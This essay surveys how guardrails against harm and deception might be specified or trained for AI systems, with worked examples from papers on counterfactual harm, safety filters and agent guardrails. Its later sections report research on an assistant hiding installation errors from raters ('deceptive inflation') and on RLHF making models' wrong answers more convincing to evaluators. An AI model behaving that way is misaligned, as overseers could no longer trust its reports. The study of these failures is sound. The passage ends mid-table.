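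Richens and colleagues also show that two stories can have the same causal equations but different intuitive answers about harm. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing two. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the theft harmed Bob, but some philosophers argue that the shot did not. To get both answers, the analyst has to choose which causal paths count, leaving out the other thief's reaction but including the torturer's. A person studying a single case can adjust the default and the paths until the answer seems right, but a guardrail needs a method for choosing them in advance.

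In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a further difficulty when there are several options. They imagine a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects).

| | Result |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 get outcome 1, 5/6 get outcome 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get outcome 2, 1/2 get outcome 5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get outcome 3, 1/6 get outcome 6 |

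Suppose a guardrail allows a change of treatment whenever it would leave at least as many patients better off as worse off. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. But no treatment leaves at least two-thirds better off than weak antibiotics. The guardrail would therefore allow a switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, and then back to no treatment.

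The circle appears because the baseline moves with every change. With one fixed default, each treatment has a single harm score and the circle disappears, but the result then depends on which default the designers chose. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which never produce a circle. All three options average 3.5, so they tie. However, average utility also rates the two treatments of Richens and colleagues as equal, and their formula was meant to distinguish them. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the individual comparison and applies it at each step of a sequence of decisions. Its harm rate is the share of people for whom an action turns out worse than an alternative, even though the action is better on average.

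### Deception as a false belief that someone intends

A definition of deception also has to describe what goes on in people's minds. Ward and three colleagues proposed one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate and test it. It applies to causal games, which are diagrams of how chance events and players' decisions affect one another and the players' payoffs. One player deceives another about a proposition if

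1. he intentionally causes the other player's decision,
2. the other player believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. he does not believe it himself.

Belief and intention are defined here only by behaviour. A player believes a proposition if he acts as though he had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had he observed it to be false. He intends to cause a decision if he would have been willing to act differently had that decision been certain whatever he did.

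Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only he knows which. He either holds his position or retreats, and an opponent who sees his move decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only if the defender is weak. The defender gains 2 if the opponent does not attack. He also gains 1 if he holds when strong or retreats when weak.

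A weak defender who retreats is attacked and gains 1. If he holds, the opponent takes him for strong and doesn't attack, and he gains 2. He therefore always holds. The opponent takes any defender who holds for strong, which is right nine times out of ten, and never attacks him. When the defender is weak, the opponent's belief is false. The defender also intends this result, because he would retreat and gain 3 if the opponent were certain not to attack. Since he holds whether he is strong or weak, he does not count as believing that he is strong. By the same test he does not believe that he is weak, even though he has observed it, so this notion of belief differs from the ordinary one.

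Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks these conditions in every possible setting of a game and accepts a new policy only if it is not deceptive. A learner trained with this check found the best honest policy in the war game and one other small game. A comparison method, which stops the learner from considering its influence on the other player, also prevented deception. But with that method, the learner learned nothing in the second game, where influence was the only way to gain anything.

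The check is a hand-written guardrail against deception, and it worked in these games. But the program received an honest policy to start from and a complete description of each game, including the payoffs, the probabilities and the other player's policy. Sahbane and colleagues call the check a proof of concept and warn that checking every setting might become intractable in larger problems.

The definition covers the seller's remark about the brakes because its conditions concern what the buyer believes, not whether the sentence is true. But it also covers surprise parties and poker bluffs. A guardrail against everything it covers would forbid some things that nobody minds, so designers would have to add exceptions for games and well-intentioned lies, and define those too.

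Other definitions give different answers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) covers cases where the deceiver expects to benefit and the victim acts against his own interests, which would exclude most surprise parties. The definition in *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention. A signal must systematically lead people to beliefs that conflict with the sender's own and change their actions in the sender's favour, but the beliefs need not be false. Suppose a dispatcher who thinks a bridge is closed regularly tells drivers it is open so that they will take a job, and the bridge turns out to be open. This could count as deception under the 2025 definition but not under Ward's, which requires a false belief. Starace and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that 39 per cent gave no formal definition of deception.

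### What a machine would need to know

These definitions are precise enough to program, but a program can apply them only if it has the right inputs.

| Input | Needed for | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| A causal model | Harm and deception | Written by hand for simple machinery; otherwise learned from data, with some untestable assumptions |
| The utility of the person affected | Harm | Written by hand for a narrow outcome such as survival; otherwise learned from what people say or choose |
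| A default action or utility | Harm | Chosen by a person for each kind of situation; a learned model may have to recognise the situation |
| The alternatives and causal paths that count | Harm | Chosen by the designers |
| The listener's beliefs | Deception | Measured roughly by asking afterwards; predicted beforehand by a learned model |
| The speaker's beliefs and intention | Deception | Tested by rerunning the planner, which uses a learned world model |
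| The proposition in question | Deception | Written by hand for a game; chosen or learned in open conversation |

The causal model is harder to obtain than the table suggests. As Sawant and Stensrud explain, a randomised trial shows how many people recover with and without a treatment, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. In the two-treatment example, half of the patients recover untreated and a fifth die whichever treatment they get. Those figures alone are consistent with an expected harm from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment. If everyone killed by treatment 2 would have died anyway, its harm is 0, and if they would all have recovered, it is 0.2. The figure of 0.1 comes from assuming that the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chance of recovering untreated. More data of the same kind would not test that assumption, though biological knowledge might.

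Utility is easy to write down when survival is all that matters. For most other harms, designers have to know how the person affected would weigh pain against money, or a small risk today against better health in ten years. People weigh these things differently, so a formula that gave everyone the same weights would misjudge many of them. A household robot would have to ask people or learn from their choices, so its guardrail would still depend on human judgement.

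The clearest advantage of LeCun's design over a chatbot is that engineers could test it for intention. A language model has no separate objective and world model that they can inspect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that observers can infer a system's beliefs about the harm it causes only approximately from its behaviour. LeCun's planner has explicit costs, so if it chose a misleading sentence, engineers could fix the listener's decision in the world model and rerun the planner. If it then chose an honest sentence, it had chosen the misleading one to bring about that decision. Engineers could write this test by hand, but its result would be only as good as the learned world model's predictions of what people will believe and do.

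### Obey humans, unless it hurts someone

LeCun gave an example of guardrails against hurting people in a 2024 interview, which is available as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. One would be to obey humans. Another would be "don't obey humans if it's hurting other humans within limits". Fridman said that he had heard something like this before, and LeCun agreed that it might have been in a book, presumably one of Isaac Asimov's stories about robots with built-in laws. LeCun was speaking off the cuff and not writing a specification. Still, it is the kind of rule that his design would need, and a programmer might begin with

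obey the order if H ≤ L, and otherwise refuse

where H is the expected harm to people other than the one giving the order and L is the limit.

To calculate H, the machine needs a default action to compare with its own. Suppose a robot's owner orders it to stay where it is while a neighbour's child is drowning in the pool. The child's utility is 1 if he survives and 0 if he drowns, and the robot would certainly save him if it tried. If the default is to stay still, obeying the order matches the default, so H is 0 and the robot obeys. If the default is to rescue anyone in danger, H for obeying is 1 and the robot refuses. The robot acts differently only because the default changed, since the causal model and the utilities are the same in both cases.

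A default can also make the rule too strict. If someone orders an AI agent to bid for a flat, another bidder may lose the home he would otherwise have bought. The agent has then harmed him if the default is not bidding. To allow ordinary competition, the designers would need a default in which nobody is entitled to the flat before the sale. But they would also have to make an exception for a tenant who already lives there and has some claim to it, so the guardrail would need to include a fair amount of property law.

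LeCun did not give a number for "within limits." If the limit is zero, a delivery robot with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian on each trip must refuse every trip. Designers could set the limit slightly above that risk, but a fleet that made ten million trips would then be expected to kill ten people while every trip stayed within the limit. It is also unclear whether the limits apply to the harm or to the disobedience. The rule mentions only *other* humans, so taken literally it does not stop the machine from obeying an owner who asks for help in hurting himself.

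The pair has an advantage with deception. The machine would refuse an order to lie only if the lie hurt someone, so it could help with the surprise party but not with the sale of a car with bad brakes. But it would also obey an order to hide a fault from an inspector as long as it predicted no injury, even though inspections exist partly because such predictions can be wrong.

In the same interview, LeCun says that designing guardrails has no "silver bullet" or mathematical proof of safety, and he again relies on trial and error. He also proposes a minimum set of basic guardrails that everyone would agree on, to which different communities could add their own. In Hart's terms, the minimum set would cover the core and let each community decide much of the penumbra.

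### How much a definition helps

Designers can define harm precisely enough to program for narrow tasks, although *Metis AI* (2026) argues that contested concepts by their nature resist the operational definitions AI needs. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps an expert classify something by giving him a shortlist of possible answers. The utility is 1 if the expert's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the default is that he answers without the software. The software therefore harms him when he gets a case wrong that he would have got right alone. Designers can write down both the utility and the default, so they only have to estimate how the expert would have answered without help.

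Even where some inputs must be learned, a definition reduces what a model has to learn. Engineers can train separate models to predict the outcome of an action, the outcome of the default and the value of each to the person affected. They can then compare the predicted outcomes with what happens and ask people whether the values are right. If the guardrail makes a mistake, they have a better chance of finding which part caused it. They would have little idea why a single classifier, trained on scenes that people had labelled harmful or harmless, gave a particular answer.

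A definition can also expose bad labels. Suppose human raters study 1,000 patients on each of the two treatments and label all 400 deaths as harm caused by the treatment. If the causal model is correct, only 100 of those patients would have lived without treatment, so 300 of the labels are wrong. The definition can't identify which 100 are right, but it shows that the labels don't measure the harm the designers meant. People make other mistakes when they label deception, and a program that checked all the conditions could catch some of them. *Closing the Loop* makes a related case for formal checking in law. Even if a person has to judge whether conduct was reasonable, a program can verify that the argument addressed every required factor in the right order and that its conclusions follow.

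Most of the remaining vagueness is in the defaults, the utilities and the limits. Is a child entitled to rescue by a neighbour's robot? How much risk may a delivery company impose on people who never agreed to it? Designers can answer such questions in advance for a machine with one narrow job. A household robot will meet situations its designers did not foresee, and if it can't stop and ask each time, it will need a model that has learned from people's judgements in other cases. Writing the rule in plain language would not avoid this, because a learned model would still have to interpret the words.

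## How would a guardrail be trained instead?

When engineers can't write a formula for a harm, they can collect human judgements of it and train a neural network on them. People can rate situations, compare them, demonstrate acceptable behaviour or label recordings of things going wrong. In each case, training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit what people supplied.

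### Ratings of joy, pain and praise

LeCun proposes that his machine find human joy pleasant and human pain unpleasant, but he does not explain how to build such drives. Byrnes guesses what LeCun might have in mind and invites him to correct the guess.

In this reconstruction, a robot moves around, perhaps at random, while recording video and sound. Paid raters then score the video frames from 1 to 10 on five questions. Is the robot interacting with people? Are people nearby feeling joy? Is the robot in human company? Is someone praising it? Is someone in pain? A weighted average, with a negative weight for pain, combines the answers into one score.

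Suppose the first four questions each have a weight of 0.25 and pain has a weight of −1. A frame in which someone laughs and thanks the robot might receive 8, 9, 10 and 7 on the first four questions and 1 for pain, which gives a score of 8.5 − 1 = 7.5. If another person in the frame has trapped a finger and the pain rating is 9, the score falls to −0.5.

A network f learns to predict the combined score y from the frame x. Byrnes does not specify a loss, but a common one for scores is the mean squared error:

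L = average of (f(x) − y)²

A classifier trained on yes-or-no answers gives a probability p of injury. The usual loss is −log p when the answer is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. For a scene where someone is hurt, the loss is 2.3 if the classifier gives a 10 per cent chance of injury and 0.1 if it gives 90 per cent.

Finally, the engineers freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost, with a minus sign because the machine minimises cost. They would also have to adapt the network to LeCun's architecture, whose planner predicts latent states rather than video. One way is to train it on the latent states that the perception module produces from the rated frames.

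The guardrail depends on the judgement of the designers who choose the questions and weights, and of the raters who answer the questions. Freezing the network does not remove that judgement, since different raters would have produced a different guardrail. LeCun's ban on learning in the intrinsic cost therefore allows a network trained this way only if the ban starts when the machine begins operating.

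A speed limit of 0.25 metres per second also reflects somebody's judgement, but anyone can read the number and dispute it. The frozen network's boundary between pain and its absence is spread across very many weights, and engineers can find it only by testing examples. Byrnes himself argues that this drive would probably not make a machine care about people.

### Comparisons between harms

A cost model can learn from comparisons instead of ratings. It uses the same preference-learning formula as a reward model, called the Bradley–Terry model, with a harm score c in place of the reward score r. If one option scores 1.1 higher than another, the formula gives a probability of about 75 per cent that a rater will call it the more harmful of the two. The loss for one comparison is −log of the probability given to the rater's choice, which here is 0.29 if the rater picks the higher-scored option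 and 1.39 if the rater picks the other. If 75 out of 100 raters call one option more harmful, the total loss is lowest when that option scores about 1.1 higher.

The formula contains only the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 fit the comparisons as well as −1.0 and −2.1 do. If raters judge a broken neck worse than a broken arm as often as they judge spilled coffee worse than spilled water, the model learns the same gap for both pairs. Comparisons therefore rank harms but don't establish which ones are unsafe. A planner that adds up penalties can still use such scores to compare plans of equal length, but a hard constraint needs a limit that the comparisons don't provide.

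Dai and colleagues (2023) supplied that line in *Safe RLHF*, a method for training chatbots. They separated helpfulness from harm, with a reward model for one and a cost model for the other. Annotators compared pairs of answers for harm and also labelled each answer safe or unsafe. When A is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

L = −log σ(c(A) − c(B)) − log σ(s_A c(A)) − log σ(s_B c(B))

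where σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. Suppose annotators label both answers safe, but their scores are 2.1 and 1.0. The last two terms then add up to about 3.5. Lowering both scores by 3.1 leaves the gap unchanged and reduces those terms to about 0.4.

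Dai and colleagues then trained the chatbot to maximise its average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. The algorithm raises the weight on the cost when the average cost is above the limit and lowers the weight when it is below, so the designers do not have to guess the right weight in advance. But the average can stay within the limit even when one answer is bad. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 5 average −0.4, which satisfies a limit of zero. LeCun's planner could use the same cost model but apply the limit more strictly, to every predicted state.

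Here the judgement of harm comes from the annotators, from the instructions they follow and from whoever sets the limit.

### Constraints inferred from what people avoid

Engineers can also learn a constraint without asking anyone about harm. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, they record people doing a task acceptably and assume they know what those people are trying to achieve. If the people consistently avoid a method that would achieve it better, the algorithm infers that a constraint rules that method out.

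For example, hospital porters can carry supplies through a ward in one minute, along a corridor in two, or around the outside of the building in three. A standard assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If the probability of choosing a permitted route is proportional to e^−(minutes) and all three are permitted, the porters should take the ward on about 67 per cent of trips, the corridor on 24 per cent and the outside route on 9 per cent. The probability that ten trips would all avoid the ward is then about 1 in 57,000. If a rule forbids the ward and the porters follow it, all ten trips will avoid it.

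In larger problems, a network g gives every possible course of action τ a value from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (permitted). The loss for a demonstration d is

L = −log [ g(d) e^r(d) / Σ g(τ) e^r(τ) ]

where r is the task score, here minus the number of minutes, and the sum covers every possible course of action. Training lowers the loss by permitting what the demonstrators did and forbidding attractive alternatives that they did not take. Forbidding the ward reduces the loss for a trip along the corridor from 1.41 to 0.31. The output is a constraint that a planner could apply to its own plans.

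The human judgement comes from the porters' conduct and from the engineers' choice of whom to record and what task objective to assume. If the porters avoid the ward only because its door sticks, the learner still forbids it. The method also learns little about options that people would rarely choose anyway. By the same formula, porters would take a ten-minute route through an operating theatre about once in 12,000 trips even if it were permitted, so its absence from the recordings is very weak evidence of a rule.

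LeCun lists four ways to specify a machine's behaviour: programming the behaviour directly, writing an objective, training the machine to copy an expert, and inverse reinforcement learning, which is closely related to this method. He says inverse reinforcement learning "produces a critic submodule", which would put the inferred cost in the trainable part of the cost module.

The rest of the critic only forecasts the intrinsic cost, but such a submodule could cover a harm that the intrinsic cost has no term for, because its standard would come from the expert. However, it would not be immutable, as LeCun wants guardrails to be, unless engineers froze it after training.

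### Failures that the machine can still avoid

A harm classifier may recognise a disaster only when it is too late to prevent it. Latent safety filters therefore combine a classifier with a second network, which estimates whether the machine can still avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes one designed to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. Writing a formula for how a soft bag deforms and when the sweets fall out would be extremely difficult.

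They recorded 1,300 sequences of the arm handling the bag. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person made it lift the bag without spilling, and in 150 it lifted the bag and spilled sweets on the table. They trained a world model on the recordings and labelled the visible failures by hand. A classifier ℓ then learned to give positive scores to the latent states of safe frames and negative scores to those of failures. Its loss is

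L = average over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) + average over failures of max(0, δ + ℓ(z))

where z is the latent state and δ is a small positive margin. If δ is 0.5 and the classifier gives a frame a score of 0.2, the loss is 0.3 if the frame is safe and 0.7 if it shows a failure.

The second network is a value function V, which should satisfy

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for an action. Suppose the arm has just yanked up the closed end of the bag. No sweets have fallen yet, so the classifier gives 1. But every action the arm could take now leads to a spill with a value of −1, so V is also −1. The network learns these values by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without new labels or further spills.

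While the arm is working, the filter checks each action a human operator or program proposes. If the predicted next state has a value above a threshold (0.3 for the real arm), the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the action predicted to be safest.

Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car whose unsafe states they could calculate exactly. The value function, which used images, misclassified 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. The filter avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting points where avoiding it was possible, and a version that received the car's true position did so from 246.

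In another simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. An unfiltered policy that already received a penalty for toppling still knocked blocks over in 36 per cent of 50 attempts. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent. In one recorded failure, the value function flagged the danger at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, whereas the classifier detected nothing until they had fallen at step 28.

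The researchers tested the filter on the real arm with a policy that had learned, from demonstrations with a secretly sealed bag, to lift the bag by its closed end. Over 15 grasps, the filter reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent, though about a quarter of the runs still had one. Most of the remaining spills were under 5 per cent of the bag, while the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85 per cent. The filter did not interfere with a better policy, which dropped a single sweet in 15 runs both with and without it.

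These results support LeCun's view that a machine can check predicted latent states against a guardrail before it acts, even when nobody can write the guardrail as a formula. But this guardrail needed examples of the harm. Researchers can spill sweets 150 times to collect training data, but they can't injure people, so for serious injuries they would have to rely on simulations, accident records or staged scenes.

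### When the world model is wrong

A filter trained inside a world model inherits the world model's errors. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the car's training data, the filter became too cautious, treating states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the more dangerous error. A world model trained without examples of a robot entering the failure region predicted that the robot would jump from there to a safe place, which made the filter's estimates too optimistic.

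One remedy is to train several prediction networks and treat a state as unsafe when they disagree. However, networks trained on the same data can share the same error. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. The networks still agreed with one another, and the comparison filters let the car hit an obstacle.

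Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the perception module infers from the next camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius q around the next prediction, and then acts on the lowest value within that radius:

V̄ = min of V(z) over all z within distance q of the prediction

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. The original filter would allow the action, but the new filter overrides it if a state within the radius has a value of 0.1. On the slippery patch, the prediction errors grew, the radius widened and the filter steered away in time.

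Cao and Bansal prove that, with high probability, the error exceeds the radius on no more than a chosen fraction of time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. This holds for runs drawn from the same conditions as the calibration data. The guarantee covers the world model's prediction errors but not mistakes in the safety labels. If a labeller had marked a harmful state as safe, the world model could still predict that state perfectly, and the filter would then not become more cautious.

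### The critic has no standard of its own

LeCun's trainable critic is more like the value function than the classifier, since both make forecasts. Their forecasts differ slightly, because the critic learns from the costs that followed earlier states, while the value function is defined on the assumption that the machine will do its best to stay safe. Neither uses human judgements of harm directly.

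Both inherit the standard they learn to predict. If the classifier counts a spill of fewer than ten sweets as safe, even a perfect value function will allow a spill of nine. An ordinary critic can help a guardrail detect harm earlier, but it can't replace the ratings, comparisons, demonstrations or labels that define the harm.

### A fixed rule with learned foresight

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested ReGuard, a guardrail in which only the foresight is learned. It protects language-model agents, which take actions as well as write text. In a driving simulation, the failure formula is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In a shopping simulation, it is the $50 budget minus the total in the cart. People wrote both formulas by hand. A small language model then learned by reinforcement learning to estimate, from a text description of the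 situation, whether the agent could still avoid failure, and to suggest a safer action if necessary.

When ReGuard chose all the actions in the driving test, it reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs and failed in 18.8 per cent. A guardrail with access to the exact positions succeeded in 85.2 per cent of runs, while the best general-purpose language model, without training for the task, succeeded in 39.5 per cent. ReGuard's main weakness was overconfidence. It recognised only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed.

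In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of the eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o, a much larger model, also stayed within it for seven, without special training.

Pandya and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the car when it predicted one. The failure rate fell because a stopped simulation did not count as a failure, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a separately trained recovery policy helped little, because the classifier often warned too late.

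The training signal also made a large difference when the researchers trained two policies to steer away from danger, judging each action as it came. The policy trained on labels from the guardrail with access to exact positions succeeded in 81.9 per cent of runs, compared with 44.4 per cent for the one trained on scores from a language model acting as a judge.

ReGuard is close to what LeCun describes, with a fixed cost function and a learned forecast of its output. It doesn't need learned judgements of harm because a simulator can measure a collision or an overspent budget. Pandya and colleagues list their dependence on reliable simulators as a limitation. A simulator can't measure whether a sentence deceives someone unless its designers have already decided how to recognise deception.

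### Labels for hazards without a formula

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) deals with hazards that are harder to write down, such as leaked passwords and unauthorised access to data. An agent might find an internal file, move it to a shared folder and then create a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data.

DreamGuard learns from labelled recordings of agents at work. A language model proposed a label for each step, following rules written for each set of recordings, and two people independently reviewed the labels. One output of the network estimates whether the next action is itself hazardous. Another estimates whether a hazard is approaching, with training targets of

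exp(−(k − 1) / ρ)

for a step that comes k steps before the first hazard, up to a fixed distance. If ρ is 2, the last three steps before the hazard have targets of 0.37, 0.61 and 1. The loss for both outputs is the same logarithmic loss that an injury classifier would use. The designers set the alarm thresholds from safe recordings, according to how many false alarms they will accept.

Lin and colleagues report that, on new recordings from the collection used for training, DreamGuard intervened in 96.3 per cent of the unsafe sequences, always before the first hazardous step, and raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of the safe ones. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about 27 sequences of each kind. On three other collections, with the thresholds unchanged, DreamGuard caught between 74 and 77 per cent of unsafe sequences, and its false-alarm rate rose to between 10 and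 29 per cent. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, so a planner could run many of them.

Lin and colleagues also tested how much the hazard labels contributed. On one of the other collections, the full system intervened before the first hazard in 34.8 per cent of unsafe sequences, compared with 9.8 per cent without training on the labels. Most of the early warnings therefore depended on someone having decided which steps were hazardous, not just on the system learning to predict what happens next.

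### Does a predictive guardrail make an agent safer?

A warning is useful only if the agent responds to it well. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents under three conditions. Some had no predictions, some could ask a language model to predict the consequences of an action, and some had to revise any action that the predictor judged too risky. In office-style computer tasks, the scores out of 100 were:

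| Agent | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional advice | Safety, enforced check | Task completion, no prediction | Task completion, enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Enforced checks improved the safety score of all four agents, while optional advice made two of them less safe. In simulated household tasks, however, enforced checks raised the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe only for Gemini, from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent, and lowered it for the other three. With the checks, the models also processed about six times as much text in the computer tasks and about three times as much in the household tasks.

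Poor predictions were part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors on recorded runs and found that several missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action. Their overall accuracy sometimes stayed high because most actions were safe. If 95 of 100 actions are safe, a predictor that never gives a warning is right 95 per cent of the time.

The agents also made poor use of the predictions. Replacing the feedback to Qwen with irrelevant text raised its safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. With inverted predictions, safety reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. This is probably because an agent whose actions keep being blocked has fewer chances to break a rule. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail recognises harm, unless the agent also completes its tasks.

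These predictors were general-purpose language models, and the agents could misread or ignore their advice. LeCun's planner would calculate its action directly from the predicted costs, so it could not ignore them in the same way. That would remove one source of failure, but the planner would then depend entirely on the quality of its long-range predictions and of the harm judgements its guardrail had learned from.

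## What do human labels and preferences get wrong about harm?

Byrnes tests his reconstruction of LeCun's social drives on an imaginary case. A machine straps people into beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips, and they become so delirious that they keep praising and thanking it. On the raters' five questions, this scene gets the top mark for interaction, joy, company and praise, and the bottom mark for pain. With the same weights as before, it scores 9, while the scene in which someone laughed and thanked the robot scored 7.5.

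All of these marks are accurate, since the people in the beds feel joy, praise the machine and are in no pain. But the marks record signs of welfare, which normally accompany welfare, and the drugs produce the signs without the welfare. Byrnes says only that the trained network might give these marks, and that a machine would not necessarily seek out such a scene. Still, the labels would give it no reason to avoid one.

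Designers could add a question about drugs, but they would have to anticipate drugging and every other way to get praise from people who are badly off. Asking the raters whether anything is seriously wrong would be better, because almost anyone who saw the straps and the drips would say yes. The guardrail would then depend on people's overall judgement of harm, which has its own weaknesses.

### Disagreement among labellers

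Training sets often give each item a single label, which hides any disagreement about it. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes an attempt to preserve disagreement about whether chatbot conversations are safe. One set has 990 conversations with about 70 ratings each, and another has 350 with about 120 each. The raters come in balanced numbers from different demographic groups.

So many ratings are useful because a small group's label depends heavily on who is in the group. If 40 per cent of people would call a conversation unsafe, a majority of five raters will call it unsafe about 32 per cent of the time. With 70 raters, this falls to about 3 per cent. The larger group makes the label stable, but two-fifths of people still disagree with it. If most of them are people the conversation insults, majority voting discards the opinions that matter most.

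People can also agree with one another and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students with programming experience to judge whether programs worked. Two students' ratings correlated at 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, but a student's rating correlated with the truth at only 0.49. If the students had made their mistakes independently, their ratings would have correlated at about 0.49², or 0.24. They must have shared many of their mistakes, probably because they checked the programs in similar ways. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

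LeCun's defenders have a good answer to the problem of disagreement. A guardrail only has to recognise clear harm, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to rank any two answers. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, LeCun writes that the intrinsic cost should be high in an "easily-recognizable dangerous situation", such as being close to a fire. Designers could block an outcome only if at least 63 out of 70 raters call it unsafe. This rule would block an outcome that 95 per cent of people would call unsafe about 98 per cent of the time, and would practically never block one that 40 per cent would call unsafe.

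The drawback is that the guardrail permits everything people disagree about, including some things that are harmful. Designers may accept that, since LeCun expects different communities to add their own guardrails. But the rule also assumes that raters are right when nearly all of them agree. That assumption is safe when the harm is obvious, as with a person on fire, but much less safe when all the raters lack the same information.

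### A failure that leaves no trace in the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people judge a system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the raters read a log of its work. The assistant can leave error messages in the log or hide them. If nothing about the installation appears in the log, the raters can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors.

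Suppose half of all installation attempts fail. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −2, a hidden failure −5 and a skipped installation 0. Raters who see an empty log think there is a 10 per cent chance that a failure was hidden, so they value the log at −0.5.

| | True average value | Average value to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 | 4 |
| Suppress errors | (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5 | (10 − 0.5) / 2 = 4.75 |

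Showing errors is better, but the raters' feedback favours suppressing them unless the raters suspect a hidden failure more than 40 per cent of the time. Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation, because the assistant's behaviour makes people overestimate how well it has done.

Very suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log, so the raters assume the assistant skipped it. Their feedback then favours long, detailed logs that they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving he has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

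They prove that, in their model, if training on the raters' feedback produces a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with one that is. The proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more labels would not help. It also assumes that the raters choose sensibly given what they believe, which real raters may not always do.

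Designers who knew exactly what the raters believed could correct for some of this, but not all of it, because a log showing a success looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. If the raters think the two cases are equally likely and value such a log at 10, designers can infer from their choices only that the values of the two cases average 10. A reward model that gives 10 to each case fits the feedback, and so does one that gives 20 to a success with suppressed errors and 0 to an ordinary success. An assistant trained with the second model would learn to suppress errors.

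Lang and colleagues tested a corrected method on four versions of their examples, with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew. The ordinary method failed in all four. The corrected method found the best policy in three, although the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Requiring nearly all raters to agree does not solve this problem, because all 70 would be reading the same empty log. Giving them more information would help. Engineers could show a household robot's raters views from several cameras, or pay for a thorough investigation of a small sample of cases.

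LeCun's architecture adds another mismatch, because people would rate the video while the guardrail receives a latent state. In a reply to a comment on his post, Byrnes gives the example of a person who is physically comfortable but distressed. The machine's latent state might mainly represent the comfort or mainly the distress. The designers would want the guardrail to assign a low cost in the first case and a high cost in the second, but a rater watching the video can't tell which one the latent state represents.

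### Wrong answers that persuade

The students who judged programs were part of a larger experiment, in which Wen and colleagues measured how well people could evaluate a language model before and after RLHF training. Besides the ten students, they recruited 35 people to check answers to questions about long stories. Each answer came with an argument for it, and these evaluators had three minutes to check it against the story. The students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run and test.

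The training made the models' answers more convincing but barely more correct. The table shows how often people accepted answers that were wrong.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
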